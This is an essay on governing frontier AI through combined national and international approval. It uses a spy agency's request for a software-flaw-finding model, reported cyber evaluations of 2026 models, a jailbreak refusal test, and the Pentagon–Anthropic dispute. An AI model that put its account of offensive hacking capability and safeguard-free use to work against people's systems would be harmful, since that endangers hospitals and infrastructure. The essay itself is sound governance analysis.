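# When a state wants an AI capability that an international reviewer would judge catastrophic

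## What would it mean to require both national and international approval for frontier AI?

A two-key system for frontier AI would let a developer train or release one of the world's most capable models only if both a regulator in its own country and an international body approved. The hardest case for this system is when the country itself is the customer. Suppose a state's signals intelligence agency, which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, wants a model that can find flaws in software that its makers have missed. A domestic company would train the model in a domestic data centre. The agency plans to repair these flaws in its own government's systems and exploit them in other governments' systems. The national regulator is inclined to approve the application, but the international body believes that the model, if leaked, could be used to break into the computer systems of hospitals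 and power grids in dozens of countries.

### What the reviewers would approve

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment of AI risks, describes frontier AI similarly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* extends the term to models that lead in a specialised domain, and to the agents and robots that people build on them. The wider definition matters for the agency's application because a model built mainly to find software flaws might lead in that domain but be ordinary at everything else.

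Developers produce such a model in a training run, which can take months and a large part of a company's computing power. The result is a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on additional data). With the weights, the agency could take a general model that both reviewers had approved and fine-tune it into a hacking tool. Companies use safeguards such as refusals, filters and access limits to restrict what a model will do for its users, but these are a weak barrier against an agency with its own copy of the weights.

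Finding software flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning it has protective or civilian uses as well as uses in attacks. A programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it, just as an intruder has to find it before exploiting it. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, a law firm's summary, general-purpose AI can identify vulnerabilities and write the code to exploit them, and criminals and state-associated attackers already use it.

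Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that regulating by capability would be more direct than reviewing a training run before it starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then someone may be trying to steal the weights. When Belfield wrote, no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Governments therefore used computing power as a stand-in for danger. The usual threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> floating point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic in a training run; GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had taken about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

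Belfield acknowledges that the case for that stand-in weakens if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduce the need for one huge and visible computation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* sets no fixed threshold. Whether and where to set a threshold matters in a two-key system because a training run below it goes to neither reviewer.

Belfield also describes a second approval stage, at release, when a regulator would authorise a model after independent tests. An agency that keeps its model to itself may never reach that stage, so the decision before training matters most for its application.

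### The two keys

The national key is the home state's power to approve or refuse a training run or a model. The home state is the one with jurisdiction over the developer or the computing site. The international key is the same power held by an international body. Belfield expected national keys to develop from simpler requirements to notify the government, and compared these keys to the approvals that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

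*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices for AI chips that could block certain computations unless they have a cryptographic licence. A very large training run might need a licence signed by all, or a majority, of a chosen set of governments. The licence could expire after a set time, so the signatories could withdraw it by declining to renew. Without such hardware, a requirement for international approval depends on the home state's promise to comply, because the data centre is on that state's territory and only its officials can enter and shut it down.

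A training run goes ahead if both the home state and the international body approve it, and does not if both refuse. Sometimes the home state will refuse a run that the international body would allow, perhaps because the model would break a domestic privacy law. This disagreement causes little difficulty, because an international permit doesn't oblige anyone to train a model. The harder case is when the home state approves and the international body refuses. If both approvals are strictly required, the state agency goes without its model. Any softer rule, such as an override, returns some of the international body's authority over the run to the state.

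No international body has the power to approve or refuse frontier AI today. The closest thing to an official request for such a body is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which leaders or ministers of twenty states and the President of the European Commission signed in September. The signatories asked members of the United Nations to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Convening states is a much weaker power than refusing approval, and neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories.

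The UN is at an equally early stage. In November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He also said that protections remain fragmented (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The UN's scientific panel on AI is advisory, and its brief that month concerned how countries can benefit from AI without building their own frontier models (summarised in Xinhua, *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity*, 2026).

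Stronger arrangements have been proposed. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, part of a draft treaty, would let an international agency deny a training run if its staff got too little access to the data. Some developers also favour an international organisation in principle. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) sets out OpenAI's view that one should "ultimately" exist and make it possible to slow frontier development when needed. The usual model for such plans is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the IAEA cannot act directly against a state that breaks the rules, but reports to the UN Security Council and to its members. An AI body that could stop a run on its own authority would therefore be stronger than the IAEA.

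National arrangements can also lack the power to withhold approval. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. The accord by itself therefore gives the government no power to refuse a training run.

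### Why two reasonable reviewers can disagree

A simple model shows that the national and international reviewers can agree on every fact and still reach different decisions, so a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that one of them has misjudged the danger.

Let V be what the state gains from the model. Let p be the probability that the model leads to a catastrophe, and L the loss that the catastrophe would cause to the whole world. The state bears only a share of that loss, s, which lies between 0 and 1. A state that looks after its own interests approves the run if

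V > s · p · L

while a reviewer who counts everyone's losses approves only if

V > p · L.

If, for illustration, V = 10, L = 1,000, p = 2% and s = 0.2, the state expects a loss of 0.2 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 4, which is less than its gain of 10, so it approves. The international reviewer expects a worldwide loss of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 and refuses. Both calculations are correct. If the agency then agrees to keep the weights on isolated machines, and this cuts p to 0.8%, the world's expected loss falls to 8 and both approve.

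| Probability of catastrophe | State's expected loss | World's expected loss | Home state | International reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1.6 | 8 | approves | approves |
| 2% | 4 | 20 | approves | refuses |
| 6% | 12 | 60 | refuses | refuses |

The reviewers disagree when p is between V/L and V/(s · L), which here means between 1% and 5%. This range narrows as s, the state's share of the damage, increases. If the state would bear half the damage, they would disagree only between 1% and 2%, and if it would bear all of it, they would never disagree. The conflict should therefore be worst when a state expects most of the harm to occur abroad, as it might if it had hardened its own networks before the model existed.

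The table has no row in which the state refuses and the reviewer approves, because in the model a state's share of the loss is never larger than the whole loss. A state would refuse something the reviewer approves only for a reason the model leaves out, such as the privacy law mentioned earlier.

There are two ways to end such a split from the state's side. The first is to raise s, for example by making the state liable for damage abroad, which narrows the band. The second is to lower p until both reviewers can accept the run, which moves the project out of the band without changing the band itself. Lowering p is more promising for the agency's model because the state has to change only how it guards the weights, not its interests. But it works only if the international reviewer can check that p has fallen, which is difficult when the project is secret.

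### What rivalry adds

The reviewer in this model is impartial and counts the state's gain of 10 as a gain for the world. A real international body would consist of governments, and some of them would be the agency's targets. If the agency's spying harms other states by 6, the world's net gain is only 4, and a reviewer who counts that harm refuses even at p = 0.8%, where the expected loss is 8. If the harm is 10 or more, the reviewer refuses however small the risk is. Signals intelligence is probably close to that case, because much of what one government learns is what another was trying to hide.

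A catastrophic-risk criterion, a rule that refuses approval when a model could contribute to harm on a mass scale, would keep such losses out of the decision, at least formally. Reviewers would have to judge whether the model endangers large numbers of people and ignore whether it embarrasses their own ministries. Governments might not apply it that way. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has been accused of blocking, on its own, updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls by consensus. A home state refused by such a body could not easily tell whether the refusal reflected a safety judgement or a rival's veto, and it would have every reason to assume the veto.

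The model also leaves out any loss from refusal beyond the state's forgone gain of 10. But the state may fear that a rival will get the capability first. In the bottom row of the table, where p is 6%, the state's expected loss of 12 exceeds its gain, so it and the international reviewer both refuse. If the state believes it would lose another 5 by holding back because a rival would pull ahead, approval is worth 15 to it, and it approves while the reviewer still refuses.

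*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that making the potential catastrophe worse does nothing to slow a race to build artificial general intelligence. The harm would fall on every racer alike, so the same risk appears in every racer's payoff and cancels out when each decides when to deploy. This differs from an ordinary externality, such as pollution that drifts across a border, where the actor ignores the harm because others suffer it.

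*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. It models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. When the states are nearly level and each fears the other's lead more than it fears catastrophe, both race. As they come to see catastrophe as more harmful, both prefer a joint pause, although each still worries that the other will cheat. Once they see it as harmful enough, pausing becomes each state's best choice. The model also includes a case in which the leader pauses and the state behind it races to catch up.

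An international key would help most in the middle of that range, where both states want to stop but neither trusts the other to. It would give each some assurance that the other's application had also been refused. But Roussel and colleagues model a system that escapes human control and ruins its maker along with everyone else. The agency's flaw-finding model is less frightening to the state that owns it. If thieves took the weights, much of the damage could fall on other countries, which is what a low s means, so self-interest is a weaker reason to expect restraint.

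### Ways to avoid the second reviewer

A state that expects a refusal may try to prevent it when negotiating the rules. It might seek a carve-out, which puts certain uses, sites or actors outside a regime's rules or inspection. A self-judging exception is a carve-out that a state may invoke on its own assessment of its security needs. A purpose test permits or bans an item according to what it is for rather than what it is.

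Any of these could take the decision on the agency's model away from the international body. A regime that covered only civilian AI, as GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* suggests, would never receive the application. Under a self-judging exception, the home state could withdraw the application by declaring that its security required the run. A purpose test would bring the model before the reviewers, but the state could truthfully describe it as a tool for repairing its own systems, even though the same model would also find flaws in everyone else's systems.

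## Which dangerous AI capabilities do governments want for themselves?

By the end of 2026, AI companies had built models much like the one in the signals agency's application. Governments' interest in such models is easiest to see in hacking. Intelligence services routinely break into foreign networks, no treaty bans hacking tools outright, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using one of the models described below. Biology is different because treaties ban biological weapons, and a pathogen is hard to aim and may spread back to the country that released it. A state can openly ask only for a model that helps it defend itself, although such a model may contain much of the knowledge a weapon-maker would need.

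### What hacking models could do in 2026

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to a limited group of partners. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the model, when told to, found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and exploiting it means using it to break in. The oldest one the model found was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

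One experiment suggests that AI models quickly got better at exploiting software flaws. Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, tried several hundred times to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. The search was also cheap, at less than $20,000 for a thousand runs on OpenBSD that produced several dozen findings.

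Those are the developer's own results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran separate trials. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Such tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation the earlier version had failed to complete. AISI notes that a jump like this can happen without a new model release. A reviewer who approves a model once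 may therefore have approved a weaker version than the one an agency later uses.

Both simulated networks were weakly defended, with nobody watching for intruders and no penalty for the model when it set off alarms. AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

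| Model | Simulated network | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones (weakly defended) | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower (weakly defended) | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy (better defended) | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

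AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy runs, so the figures are a better guide to what an intelligence agency could do with its own copy of the weights than to what a member of the public could do with the released product.

Signals agencies also break codes, and the models had become useful for that. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message or website is genuine. Its designers, who include researchers at Leiden, meant it to withstand future quantum computers, as Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not a specialist in the field, found the attack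 in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had yet deployed HAWK.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its results in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and published in July. The company left open what researchers should do if a model broke a code already in use. A signals agency that made the same discovery would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

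### Why one skill serves both repair and attack

Mythos Preview's ability to hack came from general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working without supervision. Carlini and colleagues did not train it to hack. The same improvements made it better at repairing software, because both tasks start with finding flaws. The model reads a program, guesses where it might fail, and runs the program to check. Maintainers who receive thousands of reports need proof that a flaw is real, so if the guess is right, the model writes a report with a demonstration exploit, which an attacker could also use as a starting point.

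In a two-key system, an application may therefore never mention hacking. A developer could apply to train a model that is better at general programming and get one that is also better at hacking. An international body that wanted to block the hacking capability would have to block the programming improvement too, or approve the training run and try to control who uses the model.

Intelligence agencies keep some software flaws secret because a flaw is useful for spying only while the maker doesn't know about it. Once the maker fixes it, the agency's own government is safer, but so are the agency's targets, who often run the same software. Some agencies have to weigh this trade-off internally. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the country on cyber defence, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance to which GCHQ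 belongs, warned that frontier AI could transform offensive and defensive operations within months.

### How the United States decides which flaws to keep

The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell a company about a flaw. "Equities" are the competing interests that different agencies have in the flaw. The government published the charter for the process in 2017. *The New Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process Charter* (MDL, 2017) quotes the official description of the choice, which is to notify the company or to refrain so that the flaw "can be used for operational or intelligence gathering purposes".

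A case begins when an agency learns of a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. The law-firm note *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws* explains that the agency then submits a description to the secretariat. The NSA runs the secretariat. EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017) lists the NSA as a member of the review board as well, along with the CIA, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department.

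The board then has five days to deliberate, or less if someone is already using the flaw in attacks. According to Gizmodo, the members consider many questions, such as how likely hostile actors are to exploit the flaw. They try to reach consensus on whether to disclose or restrict it. If they disclose it, the government tells the company within seven business days where possible. If they restrict it, the board reviews the restriction every year. International Business Times' *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* quotes the policy's presumption that disclosure is "clearly in the national interest" in the vast majority of cases. The secretariat must publish an annual report on the decisions.

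The process is evidence that a state can make itself weigh attack against defence by bringing together agencies that want opposite things. But it has no firm legal basis. A critic quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) called it "policy not law" and said the administration then in office or the next one could easily change it.

The process also puts national interests first. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* gives priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity, core internet infrastructure, critical infrastructure and the US economy. Foreigners benefit when the board protects the core of the internet, but no one on the board represents a hospital in another country that runs the flawed software. In the earlier model, the board's share of the loss, s, is larger than an intelligence agency's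 but still below 1. The danger to others is real. The Washington Times (2017) linked the charter's release to concern about classified US hacking tools that the government had lost and that attackers then used against victims in the United States and abroad.

AI also strains the procedure because the board reviews flaws individually, and Carlini and colleagues had already found thousands that the model rated as high or critical in severity. Security contractors checked 198 of the reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of cases. If an agency's model found flaws at that rate, a committee with five days for each could not examine them carefully. It would probably have to decide by category or let a model sort them. The process also has no step for deciding whether the agency should have the model at all, which is the decision an international key would control.

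### Is the cyber danger manageable?

Some observers think the alarm over these models is overdone. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that Mythos was therefore less exceptional than Anthropic made it sound. The AISI figures in the table partly support this, since GPT-5.5 took over The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos did.

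The record of real attacks was also reassuring for much of the year. Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In November the NCSC reported a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that even then the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, with tools that a typical attacker could already obtain. Organisations that did the basics well were still in a reasonable position. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing what they want.

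Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to eventually become a standard tool of defence, because developers will be able to use them to fix flaws before they ship the code. They compare the models to fuzzers, which feed software large amounts of random input to see what breaks. Fuzzers also worried people when they first came into wide use, and they did help attackers, but they became a standard tool for defenders.

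But the period before "eventually" could be bad. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Repair is also slower than discovery. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, partly because people had to check the reports before sending them on. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC attributes the coming danger to old flaws that people tolerated for too long and that can now be found on a vast scale. The agency went further after the Zero Energy result, titling its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

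The models do have limits. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class, Elite.

The reassuring evidence is weaker than it looks for the agency's application, because it mostly concerns criminals with cheap open models or public products with their safeguards on. The Zero Energy runs are closer to the agency's situation, in which skilled people would direct a frontier model that refuses nothing. The optimistic forecast also assumes that whoever finds a flaw reports it. An agency that keeps flaws for its own operations withholds the reports that are supposed to make the technology safe in the long run.

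However, a leak does less additional harm if everyone will soon have a similar model. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking. AISI later found a shorter gap, but cautioned that open models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. If the gap stays at a few months, an international reviewer should count only the damage a leak would do before open models catch up. Likewise, a refusal would give the world only a few more months to repair its software, and the home state would lose only a brief advantage.

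### What a state might want from biology models

The public evidence on biology is thinner. Two abilities matter here, each to different people, and one is help for novices. OpenAI's models were approaching the company's "High" threshold for biology in June 2025, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded that several developers released models with extra protections in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. This is much weaker evidence than a demonstration that the models could provide such help, but developers have continued to add protections. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the published account of its safety tests, describes training the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially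 high-risk.

A government laboratory staffed by trained biologists has little use for AI that guides novices. It would be more interested in AI that can design, for example, new proteins that bind to a chosen target. Many drugs and diagnostic tests work through this kind of binding.

A state could have good protective reasons to want a model with this ability. A model that designs proteins well might shorten the early work on a vaccine. One that recognises signs of engineering in an unfamiliar organism would help a public health agency tell a natural outbreak from a deliberate one. Defence ministries also want threat assessments, which estimate what an enemy could make and whether existing vaccines and drugs would work against it.

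Threat assessment is the hardest of these to separate from weapons work. A good assessment identifies gaps in a country's protection, which an attacker would also want to know about. The more reliable the model's answers, the closer its knowledge must come to a weapons designer's, whatever its users intend. Developers can try to remove the dangerous knowledge and leave the rest. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) encourages methods that reduce biological risk without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities, but acknowledges that these take more technical effort than blunter ones. For threat assessment, even a precise method might remove the knowledge the ministry wanted.

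Recovering from an outbreak is also harder than recovering from a hacking campaign. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines within days of a leak, but developing, making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. This makes L larger in the earlier model. But an outbreak would be more likely than a hacking campaign to reach the home state's population, so s would also be larger, and the two reviewers might disagree less often about biology than about cyber.

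### Where these capabilities cross published thresholds

An international body could draw on the EU code or companies' published frameworks to write its catastrophic-risk criterion, though none of these was written for a state customer.

The EU code requires developers to follow a process for managing risk but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks, two of which are cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Samwald and colleagues then require the developer to define its own tiers of risk, justify which are acceptable, and add protections until the model falls within the acceptable tiers. Developers must also describe whether input from governments affects their decision to go ahead. A two-key system that copied this approach would have to specify who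 defines the tiers. If the home state did, it could set them high enough for its own project to pass.

OpenAI's framework is more specific about hacking. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, with nobody guiding it, it can discover zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems that are in actual use, and turn them into working exploits. It also does so if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a broad goal. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out this level for Astra, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Constantin reports that AISI considered its Zero Energy results consistent with that rating.

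Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more specific about biology. Two of its four capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and none is specifically for hacking. A model meets the lower weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. It meets the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to create a novel weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

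| Framework | Hacking | Biology | What follows from crossing the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | developer must assess it and set its own tiers | developer must assess it and set its own tiers | add protections and reassess until the risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI | "Critical": zero-day exploits or new attacks against hardened systems with little or no human direction | a "High" level, which its models were approaching in June 2025 | stronger protections during development and before release |
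| Anthropic | none among the four thresholds | help to novices; substitute for scarce experts on novel weapons | protections against misuse and theft, with a higher standard for novel weapons |

The signals agency's flaw-finding model would be designed to cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, because the threshold's definition is close to what the agency would write as its own specification for the model. A vaccine-design model might stay below both of Anthropic's weapons thresholds, but a strong threat-assessment model could reach the higher one even if nobody used it to make anything.

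Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and its list of updates shows that it revised the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026. An international body that adopted a company's definition would need to adopt one fixed version of the text, or the company could change the body's threshold by editing its own policy.

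Crossing a threshold doesn't stop a company from releasing a model. OpenAI released Astra after concluding that its protections sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group at first. The agency could not accept those refusals, because it wants the model partly to attack hardened foreign systems. An international reviewer would therefore have to rely on other protections, mainly the security of the weights and limits on who may run the model. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic suggests security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. According to Belfield, no AI company had reached even the third level in 2024.

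## What did the United States do in 2026 when it alone controlled access?

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models reached the level of skill described above, are both American companies, so in 2026 only the US government could control who used those models. The government was also a customer, and it spent much of the year in court against Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use

The fullest public record of that dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. That July, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

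Pentagon users accepted a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. By January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons would attack people without human direction, but hacking was never in dispute. A signals agency that wanted to break into foreign networks with Claude already had the developer's permission, so the developer would not have acted as a third check in the hardest case for a two-key system.

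Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two remaining prohibitions. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitoring could not block anything.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, ordered his department to put an "any lawful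 use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to national security.

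Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces.

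If two clauses in a domestic supplier's contract counted as a veto, an international official who could refuse the model altogether would presumably provoke a stronger reaction. But Hegseth complained partly because "unelected tech executives" held the veto. That complaint would be harder to make against an international key, which would rest on a treaty the state had chosen to join.

### How the courts split

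US law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon justified its designation of Anthropic with a four-page memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Lin found no evidence that it could. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might one day supply a poisoned new version. Michael also weakened the case by emailing Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, to say that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

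Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied the statute. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and the company challenged that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September, a three-judge panel upheld it by two votes to one. According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026), the majority thought the designation was a reasonable response to the company's refusal, and worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its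 Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) explains that she read the statute as aimed at suppliers who might sabotage a product or extract data, and its history as concerned with hostile states rather than with a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

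Even a victory might not restore Anthropic's position. Constantin reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest within weeks. A state with several capable suppliers can escape one company's limits by switching to another, but that would not work against an international refusal that covered every developer on its territory.

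### Who could use Mythos Preview?

On 7 April, while both lawsuits were under way, Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme to use the model for defensive security. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the first users were a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies, plus the US government. Anthropic had briefed senior officials before giving anyone outside the company access. On 17 April, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with the White House.

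According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the NSA and NASA began deploying Mythos around that time. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a danger to its supply chain weeks earlier. Lin took the continuing talks about Mythos as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage.

The White House reportedly opposed adding about 70 organisations to the programme, partly to keep computing capacity available for government. Capacity is a practical concern because users of a large model compete for the same chips, but it is unrelated to the model's danger. National decisions are therefore open to the same suspicion as a rival's veto, that other interests might be presented as a safety judgement. An outsider who knew only that Washington wanted fewer users could not have told how much of the reason was risk and how much was the government's own computing needs.

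The Financial Times later reported that Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA prepare Mythos for offensive work. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the agency used the model in live operations. The report is at least consistent with the usage policy described in Lin's order, which allowed offensive cyber operations before Mythos existed. If it is accurate, the same model was serving both a programme that Anthropic had announced as defensive and an agency that wanted it for attack, and a purpose test would have had trouble with that combination.

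### The June order and the June memorandum

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities exceed a set threshold. A developer could ask the government whether a model under development qualified. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, some of whom the developer and the government would choose together. An earlier, unsigned draft set the period at 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

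The order expressly states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or any other required approval, so on paper it gave the government no veto. The review begins only once there is a model to examine, and its threshold covers only hacking, so a model dangerous only in biology would fall outside it.

The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark and after consulting other officials. A good argument for this choice is that few other bodies know as much about breaking into computers. But the agency with the most obvious use for a hacking model then decides which models are dangerous enough for the government to see early. Outsiders cannot check the threshold because it is classified, and developers receive the assessments only "as appropriate".

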